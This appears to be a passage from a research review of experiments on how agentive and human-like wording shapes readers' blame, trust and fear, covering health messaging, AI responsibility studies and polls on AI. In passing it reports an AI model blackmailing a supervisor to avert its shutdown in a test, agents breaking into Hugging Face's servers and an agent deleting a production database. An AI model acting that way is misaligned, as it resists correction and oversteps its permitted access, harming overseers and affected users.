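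*Vicious viruses and vigilant vaccines* (2014) tested this by having 361 university students read a fictitious editorial in favour of compulsory vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. The editorial came in four versions. The virus was the doer in half of them ("HPV preys on millions of people") and people were in the other half ("Millions of people contract HPV"). Likewise, either vaccination "guards people" or people "guard themselves through vaccination". When the virus or the vaccine was the doer, students judged HPV a more severe threat, thought vaccination more effective and were more in favour of making it compulsory.

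*Multiple Messaging Strategies for Increasing HPV Vaccination Intentions* offers an explanation. Saying that a virus infects people suggests "pursuit by an active predator", while saying that people contract a virus suggests that they get it through social contact, which they can control. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar result for H1N1 influenza. People who read "H1N1 can strike in any month of the year" rated the disease as more severe, thought they were more likely to catch it and were more willing to be vaccinated than those who read "People can contract H1N1 in any month of the year".

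But "preys on" and "strike" are also more violent words than "contract". Fausey and Boroditsky avoided this problem by using the same verbs in both versions. The students in the HPV study may have reacted to the image of a predator as much as to the grammar, and "HPV infects millions of people" would have been a better test of grammar alone.

The doer can be a nonliving thing. *Giving Radon Gas Life Through Language* (Dragojevic, Bell and McGlone, 2014) found that readers assigned more responsibility to radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, when messages made the gas the doer. Zhang and colleagues say this kind of wording makes health and safety messages about radon, viruses and tornadoes more effective.

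The tornado result is less clear. In an experiment on preparedness messages, 276 residents of Tornado Alley, the part of the United States where tornadoes are most common, felt more threatened and more likely to be affected when the wording made the tornado the doer of the action. Their ratings of how severe tornadoes are depended mainly on whether the researchers had first prompted them to think of themselves as individuals or as members of a group, and even that effect was marginal. Wording can apparently change one part of risk perception, how likely people think harm is, without changing another, how severe they think it would be.

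Zhang and colleagues found that making bacteria the doers in a sentence did not increase how severe readers thought the threat was or how much they thought they were at risk. They gave 449 American adults a two-page fact sheet on antibiotic resistance. In some versions resistant bacteria "can prey on people at any stage of life", and in others people "can pick up" the bacteria. Average severity ratings were 6.16 out of 7 when bacteria were the doers and 6.23 when people were. Readers' estimates of their own risk were 4.92 and 4.99, respectively. Their intention to use antibiotics carefully was higher when people were the doers, at 6.06 compared with 5.80, which is the opposite of the H1N1 result.

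Two features of the study may have hidden an effect on severity. The ratings averaged above 6 out of 7, so they had little room to rise. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted their results for how intense each reader found the language. If "prey on" frightens people because it is intense, that adjustment would remove part of the effect they were looking for.

They think the effect depends on where a threat comes from. Viruses, radon and tornadoes come from outside the body, and making them the doers in a sentence reminds readers how little control they have. Cancer, diabetes and obesity develop inside the body, and readers respond better when people are the doers. For instance, "I developed cancer" made readers feel more at risk than "Cancer developed in me". Zhang and colleagues class antibiotic resistance as an internal threat because people cause much of it by misusing antibiotics.

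The explanation fits many of the results, but it is flexible enough that it could also have fitted the opposite result for resistant bacteria, since they can come from outside the body too. One experiment they cite seems to go against it, because a health app that presented depression as having external causes was more persuasive when it described people as the doers.

### The "Dr. A.I." experiment

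Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, extended this research to AI. Students at the University of South Carolina read a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model released by the company Health A.I. In the story, the model recommends a dangerous home cure for the common cold, several people end up in hospital, and one dies. The students then rated, on a scale from 1 to 100, how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, and how much experience they had with AI. Afterwards they retold the story from memory. Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students and excluded 35 who did not finish or could not recall the key details, leaving 122.

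One version described Dr. A.I. as an agent and the other as an instrument. Petersen and Almor predicted that readers of the agent version would hold the AI more responsible and the company less. They expected this mainly from students with little experience of AI, who would have no other idea of how it works. There was a hint of this in earlier experiments by Kopp and colleagues. Factory workers found a robot more human-like when they read that "Paul waits patiently" during the lunch break than when they read that the "UR-5 is switched to idle mode", but technology students did not.

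The average ratings barely differed:

| Who was responsible | Agent version (57 students) | Instrument version (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Petersen and Almor had predicted that the company's average would be lower in the agent version, but it was slightly higher. They caution that averages are not very informative here because the ratings formed clusters, with 16 students giving the AI a rating of 0 and 11 giving it 100. But the medians were also nearly the same, at 50 in both versions for the AI, and 72 and 71 for the company.

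The students disagreed so much that the AI's true average rating could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 points lower to 13 points higher in the agent version, so the averages do not rule out an effect of the wording.

Petersen and Almor based their conclusions on a regression designed for ratings of this kind. It tested whether the effect of the wording depended on the reader's experience, which is called an interaction. They found an interaction for the AI's responsibility (*p* = 0.032, meaning that a result at least this strong would turn up about 3% of the time if there were no real interaction). Only students with less experience held the AI more responsible after reading the agent version.

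"More experience" is relative, since half the students rated their experience at 10 or less out of 100. Experience was also much more strongly associated with the AI's rating than wording was. The quarter of students with the least experience gave the AI an average rating of 59.6, and the quarter with the most gave it 33.8.

Petersen and Almor's description of the result for the company does not fit their published statistics. They report that all students, whatever their experience, held the company less responsible after the agent version, and that the effect was stronger among those with more experience. But the value for wording is negative (−2.01) and the value for the interaction is positive (2.42). Opposite signs mean that the gap between the versions shrinks as experience increases, and may then reverse, so it cannot both point the same way for all students and widen with experience.

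The values in the analysis of the AI's responsibility have the same pattern of signs, and in that analysis a negative value for wording means a higher rating in the agent version. If Petersen and Almor coded the versions the same way in both analyses, the least experienced students held the company *more* responsible after the agent version, and only the more experienced students held it less responsible. That would also explain why the company's average rating was slightly higher in the agent version, since most of the students had little experience.

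The sample is small for detecting an interaction. Petersen and Almor defend its size by showing that their estimate hardly changed as they added the last 15 students. But each of those students made up less than 1% of the sample, so the estimate would have been fairly stable even if it were wrong.

The two stories also differ in more than grammar:

| Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|
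| The AI "captured widespread attention" | The company "captured widespread attention" |
| The company released the AI | The company created the AI |
| The AI "tried to provide" accurate advice | The AI "was designed to provide" accurate advice |
| Based on "what it knew" about users | Based on "the company's data" about users |
| The AI "made an error" | A recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." |

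The experiment combined agentive wording with the mental verbs "tried" and "knew", so it cannot separate the effects of the two. Some of the changes may also have worked against each other, because "made an error" puts the fault on the AI, while "tried" suggests good intentions, which people often accept as an excuse.

The two versions also differ in their facts, because only the instrument version states that the company created the AI and that the data belonged to the company. A reader who held the company more responsible after learning this would be responding to the added facts rather than the wording. Both versions end with the families preparing to sue Health A.I., so every reader learns whom the victims blame, which may have kept the company's ratings high in both versions.

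### Eye movements and a $432,500 portrait

Petersen continued this work in a doctoral dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (2025), which also used eye tracking to record where readers looked and for how long. People usually slow down at a word that does not fit what came before it, such as a verb for a living thing after the name of a machine. Petersen found that agentive wording made such verbs easier to process when an AI was the subject. This wording also led readers to assign AI systems more responsibility for both good and bad outcomes.

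Petersen concludes that agentive wording carries a high risk of "unconscious AI anthropomorphism", especially for readers who already tend to see AI as human-like. But in the Dr. A.I. experiment, a questionnaire on people's general tendency to see human qualities in things did not help predict their ratings. The eye-tracking result shows that readers adapt to agentive wording and read it more easily, but this is only indirect evidence of belief. They could adapt without changing their minds about what AI is, just as someone reading a fable soon stops pausing at "the fox replied" without coming to believe that foxes talk.

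An earlier experiment found a clearer shift in responsibility, though not in the direction critics might expect. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with an AI system, for $432,500. Christie's said in its publicity that the portrait "was created by an artificial intelligence". The money went to Obvious, the art collective that had selected and printed the image. None went to the programmer whose code Obvious had apparently reused, or to the researchers who invented the underlying method.

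Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, had online participants read a story based on this case. Some read that the AI was a tool used by an artist, and others that it was an artist acting for itself. The second group assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist, who had trained the system and produced the work with it. When dividing about $400,000 in prize money or fines among the people involved, this group also gave the artist a smaller share and the technologist a larger one.

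In the PocketOS case, the artist is most like PocketOS, which used the software, and the technologist is most like Anthropic, which developed the model. If the result applies here, describing the AI as an agent would shift blame from the user to the developer. That would partly contradict the prediction that human-like wording reduces the blame placed on AI companies. However, a company that both develops and operates a system, as OpenAI did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, would fill both roles.

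Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two descriptions differed in what the AI did as well as in the language used. If an AI really works more independently, the artist does less, so it would be reasonable to give the artist less credit. They call for further research to separate the effects of the AI's behaviour from those of the language. Hou and colleagues come closer to doing this because they wrote matched passages, and their measures included responsibility rankings.

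### From viruses to AI agents

The health experiments are the main evidence that describing a threat as the doer can increase fear, but their results may not apply to AI news. A message about HPV can describe the virus as the doer, or it can describe people like the reader, who can protect themselves. In AI news, the alternative to the AI is usually a company. An ordinary reader has equally little control whether the news says "The agent deleted the database" or "Railway's system carried out a deletion command". If a virus that "preys on" people is frightening because it takes control away from them, describing AI as the doer should have less effect.

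Zhang and colleagues distinguish between external and internal threats, and an AI agent resembles both. It is outside the reader's body, like a tornado, but it also exists because of human decisions, like much antibiotic resistance. Their theory could therefore fit either an increase in fear or no increase.

The blame experiments are also limited because the restaurant story has only one person to blame, Mrs. Smith, and the alternative is bad luck. An AI incident involves a developer, an operator and often a user, and readers can blame all of them at once. They can hold the AI more responsible without holding the company less responsible, and the Dr. A.I. ratings, which students gave separately for each party, show no clear trade-off.

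The biggest difference between diseases and AI here is that a virus has no plans, so a reader who sees that HPV "preys on millions" will recognize a figure of speech. The phrase may worry them more without making them believe that the virus chooses its victims. But a reader may take "decided" literally in "the agent decided to delete the database" and conclude that the software considered its options and picked one. Human-like wording could therefore have a stronger effect for AI than for diseases, because it may change what readers think happened as well as how alarming it feels. It could also have a weaker effect, because "deleted" and "sent" are the ordinary words for what such software does, and readers may not find them striking.

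It also makes a pure wording effect harder to isolate. Changing "people contract HPV" to "HPV infects people" leaves the facts the same, but changing "was designed to" to "tried to" may add a claim, true or false, about how the system works.

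## Experiments on human-like wording, trust and fear of AI

Experiments that reword whole texts about AI have mostly found that human-like language makes little immediate difference to readers' opinions. Hou and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments between January and May 2026. Their results count against the prediction that such language makes readers much more afraid of AI. But they used neutral explanatory articles, and nobody appears to have run the same kind of experiment on news about AI systems that misbehave.

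### Five packets of articles

Hou and colleagues collected 900 responses from people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded anyone with a background in computer science and anyone who failed a reading test, which left 815. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles, and then answered questions again. There were five packets of articles:

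- language models, in human-like wording (175 readers)
- language models, in plain wording (162 readers)
- recommendation systems, the software that suggests products or videos, in human-like wording (191 readers)
- recommendation systems, in plain wording (190 readers)
- "Doomsday", a set of articles about the dangers of AI, in their original wording (97 readers)

The researchers made the first four packets by editing neutral articles, such as a feature from MIT Technology Review and OpenAI's announcement of a new model. In the human-like versions, they used verbs that people associate with human activity and made the AI the doer of the action, as in "AI is crafting content." In the plain versions, they avoided both, as in "AI is being used to produce content." As in the Dr. A.I. experiment, agentive wording and mental verbs changed together, so the results do not show the effect of each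 one separately.

One passage describes models that suddenly learned to add numbers after long training. In the human-like version, the models "have an epiphany, as if a lightbulb had switched on". In the plain version, their "accuracy would be consistently low before all of a sudden improving". Another passage describes OpenAI's new models, which "spend more time thinking before they respond" in the human-like version and "undergo a more in-depth computational process before generating outputs" in the plain version.

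Readers' views of AI's effect on society became more positive by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, whether they read the human-like packet on language models or the plain one. The average rose from 2.20 to 2.33 in the human-like group and from 1.84 to 1.97 in the plain group. The 0.36-point gap between the groups was already there before the reading, but asking questions only afterwards would have made it look like an effect of the wording.

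The questions produced 13 outcomes on five topics: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society. For responsibility, participants read about incidents such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system from most to least responsible.

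### What a Bayes factor measures

An ordinary significance test can't distinguish between an experiment that shows there is no effect and one that has too little data to tell. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor in favour of no effect is:

*BF* = *P*(data, if there is no effect) / *P*(data, if there is an effect)

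A value of 1 means the data fit both hypotheses equally well. Following a common convention, the researchers treated values above 3 as moderate evidence, values above 10 as strong evidence, and values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

For example, when they combined the packets on both technologies, the Bayes factor for fear of losing control was 7.14 in favour of no effect. The data were about seven times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it made some. This doesn't mean that "no effect" is seven times as likely to be true, because that also depends on how likely it was beforehand. Someone who had been 80% sure that wording affects this fear, which is odds of 4 to 1, should now be about 36% sure, because dividing 4 by 7.14 gives odds of 0.56 to 1.

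The calculation also requires researchers to assume how large any effect would be. Hou and colleagues assumed that effects would typically be around an eighth of the scale's width, or half a point on a five-point scale. Their Bayes factors are therefore evidence against effects of roughly that size, but much weaker evidence against small ones.

### Little effect from wording, more from alarm

With the two technologies combined, there was moderate evidence that wording had no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes (Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2). The evidence was inconclusive for the other outcome, views on whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

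The three outcomes on responsibility were among the 12, with Bayes factors between 6.4 and 7.3. This is evidence against the prediction that human-like wording shifts blame from companies to their products, at least for everyday mistakes by chatbots. However, the questions may have weakened the contrast, because they used agentive wording such as "the chatbot gives incorrect information" for everyone, including people who had just read a plain packet.

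After reading the Doomsday packet, participants saw AI's effect on society as less positive (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and were less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). The researchers included this packet to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, and it evidently could. The packet did not change how readers divided responsibility between users and developers.

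The average changes on three of the outcomes show the difference between the packets:

| Packet | Fear of losing control | Confidence in safety testing | Positive view of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
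| Doomsday | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The evidence for "no effect" is weaker when each technology is analysed separately. Of the 26 separate results, 17 favoured no effect. When Hou and colleagues repeated the calculations assuming that effects would typically be half as large, only five did, and the other 12 became inconclusive. They describe their results as generally consistent across such assumptions, which is true in that none of the 26 ever favoured an effect. But the experiment was too small to rule out modest effects on most outcomes.

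### Fear of losing control

Fear of losing control is the most important outcome for safety news, since a phrase like "goes rogue" might increase it. For language models alone, the result was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of only 1.94 in favour of no effect. The Doomsday packet did not clearly change this fear either (1.47 in favour of no change), so the researchers did not show, by their own test, that their questions could detect a change in it.

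That test probably understated the effect, because participants answered different questions before and after the reading. They first rated their agreement with mild statements, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions, and later with more extreme ones, such as that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, most likely because the later statements were harder to agree with, so the drop of 0.14 among Doomsday readers is hard to interpret on its own. Agreement fell further in all the other groups, which suggests that Doomsday readers probably did become more worried relative to everyone else.

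In the same comparison, agreement fell by an average of 0.35 among people who had read about language models and 0.72 among those who had read about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues did not test this difference, but their published figures imply that it is far too large to be due to chance. The questions could therefore detect a change, and the effect of the articles' topic was about three times the effect of wording among people who read about language models.

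For language models, people who read the human-like version ended up slightly more worried (by 0.12 points) than those who read the plain one, which is the direction critics predict. The published statistics imply that the true difference could plausibly be between −0.03 and 0.28. For recommendation systems, the difference was 0.06 points in the opposite direction. The two differences partly cancel when combined, leaving 0.03, which is why the combined result looks like good evidence of no effect.

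Both differences may be due to chance, and a direct test of whether the technologies differed was inconclusive. But people who worry about being unable to switch off an AI are unlikely to be thinking of Netflix's recommendations, so for this outcome the inconclusive result for language models is more relevant to safety news than the combined result.

### What the Doomsday packet leaves open

Hou and colleagues suggest that readers may be more sensitive to what a text says than to how it is worded. The comparison with the Doomsday packet can't establish this, because that packet was also full of human-like wording. It includes a warning that future AIs might "go rogue", an account of a game-playing system that learned to "backstab" its allies, and Anthropic's report that Claude blackmailed a supervisor in a test scenario. It also includes warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer whose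 reputation may have influenced readers regardless of how the articles described AI.

A plain version of the Doomsday packet would have helped to separate these influences. Human-like words could still have little effect in an explainer but a larger one in an alarming story. Readers have little reason to fear a model described as having an "epiphany" about addition, but "blackmailed" attributes a hostile intention to the system.

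The researchers also report that the Doomsday packet changed how people write about AI. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. The count rose among Doomsday readers, with a Bayes factor of 2.671 in favour of a change. The researchers call this "strong evidence", but by their own thresholds anything below 3 is inconclusive. In the paper's next paragraph, they describe a slightly larger value, 2.893, as weak evidence for the opposite kind of conclusion.

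The pictures used before and after also differed, so the rise may have come partly from the second picture. The best-supported result from the writing task is that the two packets on language models did not differ in their effect on people's own wording (a Bayes factor of 18 in favour of no difference). This counts against the idea that human-like language spreads quickly from articles to their readers.

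### Wording and trust

Critics also predict that human-like wording makes people trust AI too much, which Hou and colleagues did not measure directly. Inie, Druga and colleagues tested this prediction in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), using 954 people and eight pairs of invented products, including drones, legal advisers and personal assistants. Each product had a short sales pitch. In each pair, one randomly chosen pitch used human-like wording and the other used plain wording.

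Participants chose either the product they personally would be more likely to trust or the one they thought would give users better output. In both cases, they chose the product with the human-like pitch 51% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split. Inie and Bender, also on the team, advise writers against human-like wording, so they had no obvious reason to hope for this result.

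A forced choice can hide how people feel about both options. Some participants wrote that they distrusted both products and had picked the one that would do less damage if it failed. The experiment shows that human-like wording did not make products more attractive than their rivals overall, but it can't show how much anyone would rely on them. A sales pitch is also quite different from a news report.

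The plain pitches misled some readers about what the products were, even though Inie and colleagues consider the plain terms more technically accurate. One pitch used "automatic pattern matching" in place of "artificial intelligence", and a participant wrote that they would trust the product with their data "more than any AI". Another participant preferred a legal tool because it "doesn't use neural networks", but the tool did use them, and the plain pitch had called them "weighted networks".

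The later experiment may have a similar problem. Hou and colleagues assigned 200 people to each packet on language models, then excluded 38 who had the plain version and 25 who had the human-like one. This difference could be due to chance, or the plain version could have been harder to understand.

### Warm, precise or neither

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports an experiment in Germany in which 862 people read a news-style article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version emphasised the benefits of such systems and the other their risks. Each version came in three forms, which described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way.

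Machine-like wording raised trust, but only in the article about risks. The published results imply these differences in trust on a seven-point scale, compared with people who read the risk article with neither kind of description:

| Article | Neither | Human-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Benefits | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

Silva Luna and colleagues had expected both kinds of wording to help most in the article about benefits. They suggest that readers of the risk article may have found the descriptions reassuring, while readers of the benefits article needed no reassurance. The gain from human-like wording was less certain than that from machine-like wording, because it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

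These results don't show that plain wording increases trust, because "precise" and "objective" praise the chatbot. The plainest articles had neither description, and in the risk article they produced the least trust. If human-like wording had any effect there, it made people slightly more trusting, which fits the worry about over-trust better than the one about fear. However, describing a chatbot as warm and empathetic is very different from describing one that lies or goes rogue.

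Xu and Jiang (2025), in *The effects of anthropomorphic framing on senior news consumers’ attitudes*, showed 37 older people short news videos that described health AI systems as either human-like or machine-like. Participants had more positive attitudes towards the systems described as human-like, which made them more willing to use those systems. Since everyone saw both kinds of video, some participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

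Inie and colleagues found that participants aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred the human-like pitches, while those aged 66 and over strongly preferred the plain ones. The groups had only 26 and 37 people, respectively, and a reversal between neighbouring age groups is more likely to be noise than a real difference, so it would be risky to conclude that older people in general respond well to human-like wording.

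None of these experiments measured whether readers came to believe that AI has a mind, which is the most direct effect critics expect. Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025) tested for this effect in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that language models have capacities such as intentions and memory. A second study with 604 people confirmed this.

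The videos presented different ideas of what language models are for, so the experiment tested more than wording, but it shows that a short message can change beliefs about AI minds. Readers of Hou and colleagues' human-like packets may therefore have started to see language models as more like people without changing their views on control, jobs or safety testing.

### A human-like chatbot is different from a human-like description

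Much of the evidence critics cite is about human-like products rather than news reports, and that evidence is less clear than summaries of it suggest.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, its name was "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and its writing style was friendly or mechanical. Participants then rated how human-like it seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its advice.

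According to the abstract, human-like qualities indirectly reduced perceived risk by increasing trust. But trust did not differ significantly between the eight randomly assigned designs. The designs changed only how human-like the chatbot seemed, and only slightly, with writing style having the largest effect. The link with trust comes from comparing people who found the chatbot more human-like with people who found it less so, regardless of which design they saw. People who already trust AI may be more inclined to see it as human-like.

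The overall link between how human-like people found the chatbot and how much risk they saw in its advice was slightly positive. Reani and colleagues split this link into two opposing parts. People who found the chatbot more human-like also thought it more competent and reliable, and people who thought that saw less risk. But among people with equal trust in its competence, those who found it more human-like tended to see more risk, especially if they said they knew a lot about finance.

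The risk in question was losing money on an investment, and someone could think the advice safe while fearing AI in general. Silva Luna and colleagues also tested a chatbot with 868 people. People felt a stronger personal connection to a version called Kai, which had a human picture and a warm style, than to one called InfoBot, but they did not trust Kai more. Neither result suggests that human-like language in news reports would have a large effect on trust.

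### Could opposite effects cancel out?

Human-like wording can affect individual readers even when its average effect is near zero. If it made half the readers 0.3 points more afraid and the other half 0.3 points less afraid, the average would not change. Such opposite effects are plausible because a word such as "understands" could make a system seem more powerful to one reader and friendlier to another.

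The best evidence that opposite effects cancel out comes from the invented products. In the first round of Inie and colleagues' experiment, participants chose the personal assistant with the human-like description 56% of the time and the drone with the plain description 57% of the time. The researchers then repeated the experiment with different kinds of human-like wording for each product. The preference for assistants described as human-like stayed at 56%, but the preference for plainly described drones disappeared. With eight pairs of products and two rounds, a few differences of this size would likely occur by chance, so the result for assistants is more convincing because it appeared in both rounds.

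Hou and colleagues measured each person before and after reading, so their data could show whether opposite changes among readers cancelled out in the averages. If some people's scores rose and others' fell, the changes should be more spread out in the human-like groups than in the plain ones, even where the averages are the same. They did not report this comparison, but they have published their data, so others could make it.

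Until somebody shows that opposite effects on different readers cancelled out, the possibility is a reason for caution, not evidence that the wording matters. Critics who rely on it also need to predict which readers will become more afraid and which less. Petersen and Almor made such a prediction about people with little experience of AI, but it would be hard to test on Hou and colleagues' participants, because 89% had used a chatbot.

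### No test of "blackmail" or "rogue"

No published experiment appears to have taken a news story about an AI system and randomly varied a word such as "blackmail", "scheming" or "rogue" while keeping the facts the same. The closest example is a single phrase that differs between versions of the packets on language models. The human-like version says a team at OpenAI works to stop a hypothetical superintelligence "from going rogue", while the plain version says the team is "ensuring predictable and reliable outcomes from very advanced AI models".

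This is one of a great many edits, so we can learn almost nothing about the word "rogue" from the results. The two phrases also differ in content as well as tone. A reader of the first learns that researchers are preparing for an AI that might turn against people, while a reader of the second could think the researchers are fixing bugs. If the first reader became more worried, that would be partly because of the difference in content.

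Other experiments vary the facts about the AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) uses stories that vary how autonomous or sentient an invented assistant called Corion is, and measures how threatening people find AI. This can show which qualities of an AI frighten people, but not whether a journalist's choice of words for the same event frightens them.

A better test would use four versions of a news story, covering an alarming incident and a harmless one in both human-like and plain wording. It would also need more readers than Hou and colleagues' experiment, which had 337 for the two packets on language models. If human-like wording increases fear of losing control by 0.12 points, researchers would need about 1,100 readers for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, assuming that answers varied as much as they did in that experiment.

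Writing the plain version would be the hardest part. "The model blackmailed an executive" could become "the model produced a message that threatened to reveal an affair unless the executive cancelled its shutdown". This keeps the facts and avoids the disputed word, but readers may find it just as alarming because it still describes a threat. A milder version, such as "the model produced an inappropriate message", would probably frighten them less, but only because it leaves out the threat.

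## What the public believes about AI, and what changes it

Readers have ideas about AI before they open a news story. In 2023 and 2024, Americans described AI in increasingly friendly and human-like terms, while about half said they were more concerned than excited about it. In experiments, changing what people are told about AI has shifted these opinions more reliably than changing only the wording, though often not by much.

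### A teacher, a tool or a thief

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans a month from May 2023 to August 2024, with four months missing for technical reasons. They asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?", and people answered by completing a sentence that began "AI is like". After removing answers that appeared to be written by ChatGPT, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors.

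The researchers used software to group answers with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20 types of comparison. The most common were a tool and a brain (10% each), a search engine (9%), and an assistant and a robot (8% each). About 1% of people compared AI to a god and 0.5% to a thief.

The researchers used AnthroScore, the pronoun method Cheng had developed earlier with another team, to measure how human-like each metaphor was. "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because a language model assigns a much higher probability to "He is a teacher" than to "It is a teacher".

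They scored warmth with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the embeddings of words that people associate with warmth, such as words for kindness, and subtracted the average for words associated with coldness. The result is a direction, and a metaphor's warmth is how closely its own embedding points that way:

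*warmth* = cos (*e*(metaphor), average *e*(warm words) − average *e*(cold words))

Here *e* stands for the embedding, and the score runs from −1 (cold) to 1 (warm). The researchers scored competence in the same way.

Some scores are obviously wrong. "It grinds my gears" counted as warm, and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Errors like these matter less in an average of 1,000 answers if they are about as common in every month.

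Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. The 41% is hard to interpret because warmth is scored on a scale with zero in the middle, so a small rise from a score near zero is a large percentage increase.

People whose metaphors for AI suggested warmth and competence tended to trust it more. People who used human-like metaphors did too, but the link was weaker. The paper's abstract says that metaphors and the perceptions behind them "strongly predict" trust, and gives 21% as the share of variation between people that was explained. However, the time of the survey, people's age, gender and ethnicity, and how often they used AI explained 12% on their own, and the metaphors and perceptions added the other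 9 points.

People who described AI in human-like terms did not always trust it. Those who called it a thief, for example, trusted it unusually little. Women's metaphors were more human-like than men's, yet women trusted AI less. Trust seems to depend more on what kind of person people compare AI to than on whether they compare it to a person at all. This fits the experiment by Inie and her colleagues, in which sales pitches that described products in human-like terms did not make them more popular overall.

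### What the polls of 2026 asked

In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. More than half (52%) were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The question covers any worry about AI, including lost jobs and faked pictures.

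Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, covered fears closer to those that critics of human-like wording have in mind. It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

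Far fewer people say an AI disaster is likely than the 73% who say they are concerned about one. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The two polls questioned different groups of people a few months apart, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in questions. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so someone can be "somewhat concerned" about an outcome they think improbable.

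About 8 in 10 adults also consider it extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). They could hold this view because they think AI might rebel, or because they see it as a powerful machine that companies are running carelessly.

None of these poll questions is about whether AI systems have intentions or feelings, so the polls don't measure how many people hold the beliefs that critics expect words like "wants" and "confessed" to spread.

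### Why a trend does not reveal its cause

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI, with slightly different wording in the first year. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It rose to 52% by the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since.

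It is unclear whether the news caused the jump, or which change in the news did. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund found that AI news changed in several ways at once after the launch. The number of human-like sentences and the emphasis on AI as a source of danger both grew, and either could have caused the jump. Millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for themselves, and some may have found it unsettling without reading any news.

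Public fear can also shape news coverage, because editors commission stories about what already worries their readers. And an event can cause both the coverage and the fear. People who heard in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers learned something about what such agents can do. They might have become just as worried if every report had used the plainest words.

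Parallel trends in people's metaphors for AI and their attitudes towards it can be misleading. From the summer of 2023 to August 2024, the metaphors became markedly more human-like, while the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed (52%, then 51%). Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly did move in step with the metaphors for a while, improving gradually for two years before slipping from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Cheng and colleagues warn that their data cannot show whether people's metaphors affect their behaviour, or whether using AI affects their metaphors.

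A better method is to survey the same people twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveying 1,241 Americans in February and March and again in June and July. The PocketOS deletion happened between the two surveys, in April. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next 10 years was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second, which is compatible with no change. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a change of opinion.

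Quinnipiac's polls cover a longer stretch of the year. In March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that this was up 11 points from a year earlier. In September, after a summer of stories about rogue agents, the figure was 53%.

These flat results are evidence against the idea that a few months of alarming news transforms public opinion, but the news may still have had an effect. Useful new products may have reassured some people while the incidents frightened others, and few people expect a rogue agent to disrupt their own daily life. To measure how a report affects its readers, researchers need to choose at random who reads it.

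### Describing an AI as autonomous

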